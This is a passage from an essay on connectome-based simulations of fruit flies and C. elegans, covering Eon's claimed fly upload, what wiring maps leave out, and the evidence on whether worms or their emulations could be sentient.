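Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly an event activates the sensory neurons and how sharply the fly turns when a steering neuron fires, choices the company calls "somewhat arbitrary". It also notes that a living fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, while the virtual fly uses only a handful. Eon says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, which is plausible, since a fruit fly beats its wings about three times in that period. In the brain model, activating neurons that detect a looming object also activates escape neurons, but Eon hasn't connected the escape neurons to the body, so the fly can't flee. Eon also says the project doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce everything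 a fly does.

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A person who knows their positions can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to make a body move, but the virtual fly has none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that act as the engine in a living fly.

### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

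Eon's leaders were much less cautious on social media than its engineers were in their technical description. Andregg announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026) quotes a post in which co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross told viewers that they were watching "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move, not an animation or a program trained to mimic biology.

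Many neuroscientists objected. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had privately advised Eon, said in a comment quoted by Mindplex that his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence. He accused the company of trying to steal a victory that belongs to future scientists. Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, partly because the strengths of the connections are unknown.

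The most damaging objection is that the brain model has very little to do. In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Zeleznikow-Johnston suggests replacing it with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. He expects the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the controllers can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step, hiding the brain model's mistakes. It adds that the flashing neurons beside the fly in the video come from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, not from the model that drives the body.

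The virtual fly that walked with a worm's connectome raises a similar doubt. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team began the project in December 2025, before Eon's announcement, and posted a paper in response to it. The team trained an artificial network to translate activity in the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on both the visual model and flybody, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to check. Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

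These criticisms apply more to how the fly moves than to when it moves. The shuffling test showed that the response to sugar depends on the real wiring, and the same is probably true of Eon's fly. So the connectome may well determine that the fly eats when its leg touches sugar, even though it doesn't determine how the legs move. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without a body. The body gives the model feedback from its own actions, which is important for experience according to some theories, but it doesn't make the brain any better at learning, remembering or weighing one need against another. If the brain model felt nothing in 2024, the walking and grooming in the video are little reason to think that it feels anything now.

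Eon also could not have uploaded any particular fly, because its simulation combines data from several. The brain's wiring comes from one animal, the visual model combines reconstructions of several small pieces of tissue, the body comes from a scan of another fly, and the movements come from still others. Mindplex quotes Andregg as saying that Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the fly that supplied the brain's wiring, and that the company plans to scan both brain and body.

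### Maps that include the nerve cord

Two maps published in 2026 provide some of what Eon's fly lacks. One, which appeared in *Nature* on 8 June, covers the brain and nerve cord of an adult female. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the researchers also worked out which muscles and organs many of the neurons connect to. They then simulated how signals spread through the network to estimate how much each neuron influences the others.

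Most neurons that control a body part receive their strongest connections from sensory neurons in the same part. For example, sensory cells in the throat have the most influence over the throat's motor neurons. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops and may coordinate them. The central regions of the brain have only weak connections to the loops, and Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, suggested that these regions act more like supervisors. Other scientists cautioned that the anatomy may not predict how the circuits behave, so experiments still have to test this.

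If the loops do produce most of a fly's actions, a future simulation might walk and groom using its own simulated nerve cord instead of ready-made controllers. That would make it a much better copy of a fly, but we could infer even less about the central brain from its walking. Any experience is more likely to arise in the central brain, in structures such as the central complex.

The other map is of a male and contains 166,700 neurons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researchers sorted these into 11,710 types. They put the finished data online the same day *Nature* published the female map, and their paper appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. Anyone can download all the connections as a single 1.1-gigabyte file.

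### Doom, Minecraft and Bitcoin

Programmers did so almost immediately. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that by the end of September they had connected versions of the fly's wiring to Doom, Minecraft, fighting games, trading bots, virtual bodies and web browsers. Others had it control a robot, park a car or trade Bitcoin. Some coverage repeated the language of Eon's announcement. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) came out eleven days after the *Cell* paper.

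To make a connectome play Doom, a programmer has to convert the picture on the screen into activity in the fly's visual neurons, decide how every neuron behaves, and convert the activity of some output neurons into key presses. The connectome doesn't specify any of this. A fly has neurons that make it turn left but none for firing a shotgun, so the programmer has to choose other neurons to control the shotgun.

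In a full loop, events in the game would affect the simulated senses, the signals would travel through the fly's wiring, and the output would control the player's next action. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most of them lack such a loop. For example, the Beat Saber fly barely uses its visual input, and in some other projects an added program does most of the playing.

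Some programmers instead train the connectome with backpropagation, a standard method that works backwards from a network's mistakes and adjusts the connections that contributed to them. The trained network may keep the fly's layout, but training changes the strengths of its connections to suit the game. Mineault says getting a full loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem, though some people are experimenting with more realistic forms of learning.

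A fair test of whether the fly's wiring contributes anything is to compare it with a scrambled version in which every neuron keeps the same number of connections. Popular AI reports that a study from October 2026 made this comparison with the male map, and that the real wiring did better on two artificial cognitive tasks. Another study found no consistent advantage on hashing, which turns data into short codes. Even a clear advantage would show only that the fly's wiring is a useful network design, not that the network works like a fly's brain or feels anything.

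The games also make it hard to say what a simulated fly would feel, if it felt anything. Activity in the sugar neurons of Eon's fly at least represents sugar, but in Doom the programmer decides what each signal represents, so a virtual injury to the player need not affect any neuron that detects injury in a fly.

The table below compares the main fly systems. "Learning" means changes to the model while it is running, as opposed to training beforehand.

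| System | Neurons | Neuron model | Body | Learning | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain model (2024) | 127,400 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | None | None | No movement; researchers read the activity of output neurons |
| Visual motion model (2024) | 45,669 | Smooth voltage, no spikes | None | None; trained beforehand | No movement |
| NeuroMechFly v2 (2024) | None needed | Chosen by the user | Walking body with eyes and odour sensors | None built in; users can train a controller | Oscillators and rules, steered by two numbers |
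| flybody (2025) | None from a fly | Artificial neural networks | Walking and flying body | None; trained beforehand | Networks trained to copy recorded flies |
| Eon's virtual fly (2026) | About 140,000, plus the visual model | Leaky integrate-and-fire | NeuroMechFly | None | Ready-made controllers, steered by a few output neurons |
| Games and gadgets (September 2026) | Up to 166,700 | Varies | Game characters, robots, virtual bodies | Varies; often trained beforehand | Mostly programs and connections that the programmer added or trained |

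## What a wiring diagram leaves out

The maps that include the nerve cord let researchers test how much of a fly's behaviour its wiring can produce without ready-made controllers. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the female and male maps in virtual bodies, using the same simple neurons as Shiu and colleagues. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend. A leg resisted when one of its joints was pushed, and usually still did after Muñoz Arias replaced the muscles with simulated electric motors. But neither fly could hold itself up, walk on six legs or stay level in the air.

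Living flies manage all of this, so the models must lack something that the animals have. *A connectome is not enough* (Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, 2021) lists at least 15 areas that need more work before anyone can understand the fly's brain, even with a finished map. Some of the missing information doesn't show up under an electron microscope, and some changes from minute to minute in a living animal, so a map of a single dead one can't record those changes.

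### Strength, electrical synapses and cell shape

*Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, warns that how the number of synapses in a connection relates to its strength is poorly understood, and that the two may not be proportional. The synapse counts are also uncertain. The female map that Muñoz Arias used has about 42 million synapses and the male map has 124 million, although they have similar numbers of neurons. An earlier map of another female had 54.5 million in the brain alone, so much of the difference probably comes from how the software detects synapses.

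The synapse counts do carry information, since the feeding neuron MN9 almost stopped responding to sugar when Muñoz Arias shuffled them, as it had in Shiu and colleagues' similar test. But a living fly also extends its proboscis when its feet touch sugar, and neither model reproduced this. The signal from the feet must cross three or four connections to reach MN9, and it fades on the way when synapse counts are used as connection strengths. Eon's simulated fly does eat after stepping on sugar, but the company's software passes the contact on to taste neurons in the brain model, and this may bypass the weak route.

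Another problem is that electrical connections called gap junctions are hard to see in the images used to map flies, though maps of the worm include them. In a living fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through gap junctions with the motor neuron for the jump. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons in the female map, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In their simulation, the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron did not respond until they added an artificial connection on each side.

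The simple model neuron also has only one voltage, so it makes no difference where on the cell a signal arrives. In a living fly, the location can matter a lot. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen give the example of T5, a cell that detects which way a dark edge is moving. It needs to respond differently at the base and the tip of its branches, but its main inputs all seem to release the same chemical. The cell therefore probably has different receptors in different places, and the map doesn't show receptors.

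A synapse on a neuron's axon can cancel or amplify the signal leaving the cell. Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, used the male wiring map to find eight neurons that form such synapses on the giant fibres. When they activated these neurons in living flies, the giant fibres became more excitable, as expected from the wiring. The map showed where the synapses were, but a model that gives each neuron a single voltage would lose that detail.

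### A silent eye and a loop that never stops

A hobby project from September 2026 shows how such omissions can disable whole parts of a simulated brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes the project, which simulates the complete male map, uses a webcam for eyes and drives the legs of a small walking machine.

When the builders fed the brightness of the webcam image into the model's photoreceptors, the signal reached the lamina, the next stage of the visual system, but disappeared in the medulla, the stage after that. The neurons that carry visual information onwards fired 0.9 times a second whatever the camera pointed at.

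In a living fly, most cells in the early stages of vision don't spike. They release more or less of their chemical signal as their voltage changes, so even a small change gets passed on. If an image raises the voltage of a simulated leaky integrate-and-fire neuron by 3 millivolts but the neuron needs 7 to fire, the next cell receives no signal. Inhibiting a silent neuron doesn't affect the next cell either, because the neuron was already sending it nothing.

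To avoid this problem, the builders skipped the first three stages and used an ordinary program to calculate how the image is moving and stimulate the model's motion-detecting cells directly. The wiring works from there. Movement in one direction made the steering neuron DNa02 fire 26 times a second on the left and twice a second on the right, and an approaching object made the giant fibre fire 132 times a second. The makers of one of the Doom flies instead tried to activate the inactive stages with a constant electric current, but the neurons further along still did not fire.

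The second fault is in a loop that joins the antennal lobe, the fly's first smell centre, to the mushroom body, where it learns about odours. Any stimulus that raises the voltage by more than about 7 millivolts sets off about 410 neurons, which then each fire 400 times a second, close to the limit of about 450 set by the model's 2.2-millisecond pause after each spike. The loop never switches off, and it keeps the rest of the network firing at about 12 spikes a second. The builders point out that many real neurons respond less and less to constant stimulation, but a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does not.

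Minnick and colleagues found a similar loop in the female map and traced it mainly to missing electrical synapses. In living flies, one group of neurons in the antennal lobe excites its neighbours mostly through electrical synapses. These neurons also make chemical synapses, and the model treats every one of those as full-strength excitation. As a result, each odour activated about 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in living flies. Even a weak odour could start the loop, and 67% of the Kenyon cells then kept firing after the odour was gone.

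The model also treated APL, a neuron that normally inhibits the Kenyon cells, as excitatory, because software had misidentified the chemical it releases. Correcting this helped, but not enough. When the team instead reduced the output of the one troublesome group of neurons to 15% of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7% of the Kenyon cells.

### Learning

In a living fly, dopamine neurons that signal punishment weaken the synapses of whichever Kenyon cells are active at the time. Some of those synapses connect to neurons that promote approach, so the fly later avoids the odour it smelled when it was punished.

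Minnick and colleagues added this kind of learning to their model, though they supplied the punishment signal themselves instead of letting the model's dopamine neurons produce it. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of an odour, and afterwards none did. But flies given the punishment signal without the odour also avoided the odour, because their Kenyon cells were firing constantly. After the team weakened the loop, only flies given the signal and the odour together learned to avoid the odour. The model's ability to learn what predicts punishment therefore depended on the strength of one class of synapse, and the map doesn't record that strength.

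The team uses the word "valence" for the balance between the model's approach and avoidance neurons. A hand-written rule uses this number to turn the fly towards or away from an odour. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and fixed the number at +1, a fly with intact wiring and one with shuffled wiring each found about 23 of 32 food sources. A positive value in this steering rule is no evidence that the odour feels good to anything.

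### Signals that need no wires

Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells the neurons aren't connected to. The best measurements of how much this matters come from the worm. For the *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded over the next 30 seconds. They recorded 113 worms and tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

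The team then compared these responses with those of a simulation based on the worm's connectome. The simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair would have. The fit remained poor even with the best possible strength and sign for each wired connection.

Wireless signals explain part of the mismatch. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides or monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In normal worms, a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections, produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. These responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through wireless signals,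 some of which arrived in less than a second.

The worms in these experiments could barely move, and their genetic modifications made them sluggish, so signals may spread differently in a healthy, crawling worm. Some of the mismatch may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response at all, which is a problem for any simulation that predicts responses from wiring.

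*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps where wireless signals could go in the worm. It reports that only 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release monoamines, but at least 235 have receptors for them. Of the 1,940 possible links between these neurons, 96% have no synapse or gap junction alongside them.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, did the same for neuropeptides. They linked two neurons if one makes a neuropeptide, the other has a matching receptor, and the two are close enough together. This network contains over a third of all possible links, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network, and only about 5% of the neuropeptide links coincide with a synapse. Like the previous map, this one relies mostly on which genes are active in each neuron, so both show which signals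 are possible but not when a worm sends them.

Comparable work on flies is less complete. *Cell type-specific driver lines targeting the Drosophila central complex* (2025) reports where 41 neuropeptides and 18 of their receptors occur in the central brain. Wang and Lehmann (2026), in *Neuropeptide F-expressing neurons in Drosophila constitute centrifugal pathway to optic lobes*, located about 50 neurons that make neuropeptide F, which helps regulate feeding, sleep, learning and the response to stress. Another neuropeptide, SIFamide, affects sleep and sexual behaviour. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen note that only four neurons seem to make it, but its receptors occur throughout the brain. A whole-brain simulation may include all four neurons, but in the simulation they can influence only the cells they are wired to. Shiu and colleagues' model has a similar problem with dopamine neurons, because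 each spike affects the next neuron briefly and doesn't change how it responds later.

### Glia, hormones and the state of the body

Glia are the other main cells of the nervous system. Besides supporting and insulating neurons, they absorb the chemicals that neurons release, which helps determine how long a signal lasts. In the simple fly models, every signal fades at the same fixed rate. Glia also receive synapses from neurons, and Scheffer and Meinertzhagen say the purpose of these synapses is still unclear.

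Some neurons release hormones, which can reach the whole body. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* (McKim, Gera and colleagues, 2026) combines the fly's wiring with data on gene activity to study what controls these neurons and which cells might respond to their hormones. Most of its predictions still need testing in living flies.

Hormones and neuropeptides help adjust an animal's behaviour to its needs. A thirsty fly, for example, extends its proboscis when it tastes water and stops responding when it has had enough. Shiu and colleagues' model responds to water every time, and Minnick and colleagues' model never does. Neither model includes thirst, so neither can adjust its response to the fly's need for water. Hunger can also bring extra circuits into use, as *Hunger Recruits a Parallel Circuit Encoding Alcohol Reward* (2025) reports for flies and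 alcohol.

### Reflexes without feelings

These omissions affect some behaviours more than others. The models do best at reflexes such as extending the proboscis to sugar, which depend on short chains of strong connections. Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway generally worked in their simulation if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. But reflexes are poor evidence of feeling. Better evidence in flies comes from reactions that outlast a threat, responses that change with the fly's needs, and learning from punishment, all of which rely heavily on neuromodulators, hormones or changes in synapses.

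A simulated fly might therefore pull its leg away from something hot even though nothing in the model could make the heat feel bad to it. This is a good reason to doubt that the simplest models have pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It is a stronger reason than general inaccuracy, because the models leave out the parts most closely tied to the evidence for such feelings.

This argument isn't conclusive. Some wireless signals in the worm act about as fast as ordinary synapses, so not all of them have to do with mood or motivation. A being that can't learn might also still feel. People with severe amnesia can be in pain, and we know this partly because they tell us. A fly model can't report pain, and without learning or lasting states it gives us very little other evidence of feeling, but that doesn't prove that it feels nothing.

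An omission can also prolong activity, as the stuck loop shows. If activity in the mushroom body were felt, a model that could not end it might be worse off than a living fly. There is little reason to worry about this particular loop, because it responds in much the same way to any odour and, in Minnick and colleagues' version, its output favours approach over avoidance. A future model with realistic punishment signals and nothing to switch them off would be more worrying.

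### Which details a simulation might do without

A functionalist can reply that a simulation needs only the effects of dopamine, not dopamine itself. A modeller could represent dopamine with a number that rises after punishment and changes how strongly other neurons respond. People who think that experience requires living tissue would reject this, but other omissions have already proved easy to fix. Adding one connection on each side restored the signal for the escape jump, and Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model avoids the silent medulla by using voltages that vary smoothly.

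Some details also make little difference to what a circuit does. When Muñoz Arias shuffled connections only among neurons of the same type, MN9 responded to sugar about as well as before. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Simulating motion detection in the Drosophila visual system with connectome data* describes a simulation suggesting that T4, a motion detector like T5, may need only a single voltage. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that Shiu and colleagues' model omits cell shape, gap junctions, neuromodulation and internal state, yet the model's predictions were mostly correct. But someone who thinks the models capture reflexes without feelings would also expect them to predict feeding and grooming well.

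Minnick and colleagues suggest adding the omitted features back one at a time and repeating the tests after each. To help with the question of moral status, the tests would have to cover lasting reactions to threats and changes in behaviour with hunger, as well as reflexes. A modeller could also build two versions with neuropeptides, one with the real pattern of receptors and one with a random pattern. If both behaved equally like a fly, the exact pattern would probably not matter much.

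Experiments on living flies could test the same thing. Researchers could block one neuromodulator and see whether the flies still flinch at a threat and whether they stay agitated afterwards. If they flinched but calmed down at once, a model without that neuromodulator or a substitute for it would probably lack the lasting state too. Researchers could also stimulate a fly's neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, to measure how much of the signalling a model based only on wiring misses.

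Modellers may still find it hard to know when to stop adding detail. A reviewer of Tuthill's virtual fly with a worm's connectome wrote that it is generally unclear which biological quantities they should measure, or how precisely. Experiments like these could at least show which details a fly needs to behave as it does. If flies feel anything, a functionalist could treat the results as a rough guide to what a simulation needs in order to feel, but on the biological view they would be a guide only to how it behaves.

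## Whether the worm C. elegans is sentient

If living worms feel nothing, even a complete simulation of one would feel nothing. *C. elegans* learns quite well, though biologists once assumed it was too simple to learn. It also sleeps, takes more risks for food when hungry, and keeps fleeing for a minute or more after an electric shock. Researchers disagree about whether any of this is evidence of feeling.

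### Learning, sleep and sensitivity to harm

The worm's changing responses to repeated taps are weak evidence of feeling, because even the single-celled *Spirostomum* can become more sensitive to a stimulus.

Associative learning, in which an animal connects one thing with another, is better evidence. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) reviews what worms can learn. Worms normally crawl towards salt, but after at least 15 minutes with salt and no food they strongly avoid it, though this aversion fades within five minutes. Worms also learn to avoid harmful bacteria that initially attract them. However, *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* notes that most experiments on aversive learning in worms involve avoiding starvation, not pain or injury, so they are better evidence about whether hunger feels bad to a worm than about whether injury does.

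In experiments, worms failed to connect a signal with a later event when there was a gap between the two. Some theorists treat the ability to do this as an important sign of consciousness. Nobody has clearly shown that worms can reverse what they have learned when a signal for something good starts to predict something bad.

Worms sleep for about two hours at the end of each larval stage. During this sleep, about 75% of the neurons that are active in a waking worm fall silent, and the worm responds more slowly to harm. The anaesthetics isoflurane and ketamine affect worms more strongly at higher doses, as they do vertebrates, but propofol has no such effect. Morphine delays a worm's reaction to heat. These findings show that the worm's whole nervous system can change state and that drugs can dull its responses, but both could happen in an animal that never feels anything.

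### Crossing a barrier to reach food

In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans* (2016), Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues made worms choose between food and safety. They drew a ring of fructose, one centimetre across, on a dish without food. The fructose was concentrated enough to dry out and kill a worm. They placed ten worms inside the ring and, outside it, two drops of diacetyl, which smells like food to worms. Then they counted how many worms got out within 15 minutes.

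About 30% of the worms crossed the ring without the smell of food, and 80% crossed with it. When the team made the ring one and a half times as concentrated, almost none crossed, even with the smell. But after an hour without food, about half crossed the stronger ring, and after five hours even more did. The worms behaved as if they were weighing the danger against their need for food.

The team also worked out how an hour's hunger changes the choice. Two neurons called ASH detect the fructose and make the worm turn back. In a well-fed worm, another pair, RIM, releases tyramine, which makes ASH more sensitive. Hunger makes RIM less active, so less tyramine reaches ASH and the worm tolerates a stronger barrier. When the researchers put tyramine on the dish, hungry worms behaved like well-fed ones. When they silenced RIM in well-fed worms, about half crossed the stronger ring, just as hungry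 worms did.

RIM has no synapses onto ASH, so a simulation based only on the worm's wiring would leave this signal out. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* reports that gut infections can override the effect of hunger on the choice.

### Running from a shock

Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, passed an alternating current through dishes of feeding worms. At 30 volts, the worms suddenly crawled two to three times as fast and left their food. After a shock of only five seconds, they kept up the faster pace for about a minute and a half. They also sped up on dishes covered entirely with food, so leaving the food wasn't what made them speed up. Mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide production stayed fast for much longer, which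 suggests that neuropeptides help to end the response.

Tee and colleagues suggest that the response may reflect "a form of emotion, akin to fear". They rely on a framework in which an emotional state outlasts its cause, grows with the strength of the stimulus, is positive or negative, and affects responses to other things. The worms' response clearly outlasts the shock. It also tends to last longer after a 75-volt shock than a 30-volt one, although a one-minute shock at 75 volts did not increase their speed.

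The evidence that the state is negative is weaker, resting mainly on the worms' indifference to food. The shock might simply have triggered a burst of crawling that overrides feeding. A better test would be whether a shocked worm also reacts more strongly to other threats, or later avoids a smell that was present during the shock. *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a standard way to run the experiment and reports that it reliably produces minutes of faster crawling. That makes the behaviour easier to study but doesn't show whether it involves fear.

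### A checklist for worm consciousness

Becerra and colleagues compared the worm with six hallmarks of consciousness that they drew from several theories:

| Hallmark | Found in worms? | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states of the whole nervous system | Yes | Sleep, and coordinated activity during crawling and turning |
| Combining information | Yes | Circuits that combine touch, temperature and chemical signals |
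| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | Preferences that change with hunger and experience |
| Embodiment and a sense of self | Perhaps | Copies of movement commands reach sensory circuits; worms recognise others by scent |
| Representing things in the world | Not known | Little sign that worms map objects or their own bodies |
| Selective attention | Not known | No clear evidence either way |

They also looked for ignition, the sudden spread of a signal through a global workspace, and found no report of it in worms.

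The two tests that the worm clearly passes are not very demanding. Becerra and colleagues also cite a positive value of a measure related to integrated information theory's Φ as evidence that worms combine information. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons had only two possible states, the nervous system would have about 8 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far too many for an exact calculation. The calculation therefore used a simplified network of six identical units. Since the theory gives even a simple light sensor a positive Φ, a positive value for six connected units is not surprising.

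Becerra and colleagues don't conclude that worms are conscious. They argue that some hallmarks may be too demanding, since a raw feeling such as hunger or breathlessness might not represent anything in the world. Their checklist concerns consciousness of any kind, and flexible evaluation is the only hallmark that bears directly on whether experiences feel good or bad. They answer "perhaps" on whether worms have it.

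### Assuming that all animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues in a paper in *Mind & Language* that checklists are the wrong way to determine which animals are conscious. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she applied the markers from an influential review of octopuses and crabs to *C. elegans*. The worm has neurons that detect harm and parts of its nervous system that combine information. It also responds to painkillers and learns by association. Andrews argues that this should count as substantial evidence of sentience under the review's own rules.

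This leaves three options: accept that worms are conscious, reject those particular markers, or reject using markers at all to decide which animals are conscious. Some critics choose the second because they are confident that worms feel nothing. Andrews chooses the third. She says that nobody can tell which markers matter without a secure theory of consciousness. She thinks researchers are more likely to find one if they assume that all animals are conscious and study how they are conscious, starting with simple animals such as the worm. Asimov Press' *What It's Like To Be A Worm* similarly describes *C. elegans* as an ideal test case, because researchers can compare theories with detailed data on its nervous system.

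Andrews's proposal to assume that worms are conscious has some appeal as a way of choosing experiments, because researchers who dismiss worms in advance won't look for the simplest forms of experience. But the assumption isn't evidence that worms are conscious. If they aren't, researchers who treat them as the simplest conscious animals could mistake ordinary features of nervous systems for the basis of consciousness. The proposal also concerns consciousness in general, so someone who accepts it would still need to ask whether anything feels good or bad to a worm.

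### No sense of where things are

Klein and Barron argue in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016) that experience depends on a brain that builds an integrated model of the animal's body and surroundings. They think insects have such a model and nematodes don't. A hungry worm crawls around more, but it doesn't head for a place where it previously found food. Its behaviour seems to depend on the signals it is currently receiving and the state of its body.

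Becerra and colleagues reply that fruit fly larvae search for food in much the same way. Klein and Barron could accept that larvae might lack experience too, even if adult flies have it. A more serious objection is that some feelings don't seem to involve a sense of space. A person can feel sick or anxious without the feeling being about anything around them. If a creature could have only feelings like these, it might suffer without any model of where it was.

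The argument therefore depends heavily on Klein and Barron's theory of experience. The evidence about worms could also change, because some experiments suggest that they can learn to associate places with food or harm.

### A decision that takes three neurons

The philosophers Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch give a different reason for doubt in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (2025). Some of the worm's trade-offs need only three neurons: one that detects something attractive, one that detects something harmful, and a third that receives signals from both. The worm keeps going if the attractive signal is stronger and turns back if the harmful one is. Nothing in this circuit has to represent food, danger or the worm itself.

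Ghosh and colleagues' computer model supports this point. It included only RIM, two motor neurons, and the neurons that detect diacetyl and fructose. The team adjusted the model to match the choices of well-fed worms. When they made RIM less active to imitate hunger, more virtual worms crossed the barrier, much as hungry living worms did. Few people would think such a small program feels hunger or pain.

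The neurobiologist Björn Brembs worries about where this reasoning leads. He says that once researchers know the worm's circuit, its trade-off comes down to a single inhibitory synapse. That is too simple for the hunger effect in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, which involves tyramine acting without a synapse, but his broader point still holds. In courting flies, rising dopamine activity gradually suppresses neurons that detect threats, so a male that keeps courting despite danger may not be weighing one thing against another either. If finding a mechanism is enough to dismiss a behaviour, researchers could eventually dismiss every behavioural sign of sentience as neuroscience advances.

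Brown and Birch answer that the kind of mechanism matters. They describe seven ways an animal might make a trade-off. Four involve feelings. For example, the animal might compare several pleasant and unpleasant experiences at once, or one feeling might capture its attention and drive its next action. The other three need no feelings: one unconscious drive might suppress another, the animal might learn habits from an unconscious reward signal, or it might follow a fixed rule that evolved.

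Experiments can help tell these apart. Bumblebees, for example, will land on an uncomfortably hot feeder if it offers much sweeter food than a cool one. They choose before they land, so they must rely on what they have learned about the feeders and not just on the heat and sugar they are sensing. After an electric shock, hermit crabs are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and they judge a shell by its size, weight, fit and other features.

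Brown and Birch conclude that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them good evidence of sentience, while those of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some. "None" seems too strong, because one feature on their list is combining information from several senses or over time, and Ghosh and colleagues' worms combine smell with the detection of fructose. Ghosh and colleagues also infer from their model that tyramine builds up over several minutes, which they compare to a form of memory. But this is still much simpler than remembering a place and deciding whether to return.

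The worm therefore shows that a trade-off alone is weak evidence of sentience. Trade-offs may still be useful evidence in other animals, but researchers need to know how the animal makes them. They also need better evidence from humans, since it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can make such trade-offs just as well unconsciously.

### How likely is it?

Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues, who worked on invertebrates at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published their personal views on invertebrate sentience in 2019. They disagreed about whether to give numerical estimates. Daniela Waldhorn instead gave *C. elegans* a verbal rating of "probably no", because she found the evidence weak and the worm's behaviour simple and highly stereotyped.

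Laura Duffy later produced a numerical estimate for Rethink Priorities in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. The average probability that the worm is sentient was 6.8%, but the median was 0.4%, and the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 0 to 26.8%. Duffy started with three colleagues' judgements, weighted equally. She then compared the number of signs of sentience in worms with the number that also occur in unconscious human processes, and adjusted the probability up or down. She counted signs that nobody had looked for as absent, and used a formula that keeps the adjustments small.

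The 6.8% figure is much less informative than it looks, because it mostly reflects the starting judgements, which averaged 7.8%. Two of the three colleagues gave worms less than a 2% chance of being sentient. The third, Waldhorn, said "probably no", which Duffy interpreted off the cuff as 10 to 35%. The midpoint of that range, 22.5%, adds 7.5 percentage points to the three-person average, so this one interpretation accounts for nearly all of it.

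Birch lists nematodes as an investigation priority, without giving the worm a probability of sentience. He doesn't yet list them as sentience candidates because the present evidence gives little reason to think they have internal representations. The worm's small nervous system makes it unusually practical to look for such representations. Becerra and colleagues suggest recording the worm's neurons while repeating the learning tests it has failed, this time using threats that matter more to it, such as dangerous bacteria.

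### What this means for a perfect emulation

If worms feel nothing, a perfect emulation of one feels nothing either, whether or not computation is enough for experience. If worms are sentient, a functionalist should think a virtual fructose barrier might be unpleasant to the emulation, but a defender of the biological view should not.

Someone unsure whether C. elegans is sentient, and whether computation is enough for sentience, can multiply the two probabilities. If she accepts Duffy's average of 6.8% for the worm and gives a 50% chance that computation is enough, she should give a perfect emulation a 3.4% chance of being sentient. If she starts from 0.4% instead, the chance is 0.2%. Both results warrant concern if she ignores only chances below 0.1%. Today's worm simulations are much cruder, and if she gives them a 1% chance of performing enough of the right computations, their chance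 of being sentient falls below 0.1% on either estimate.

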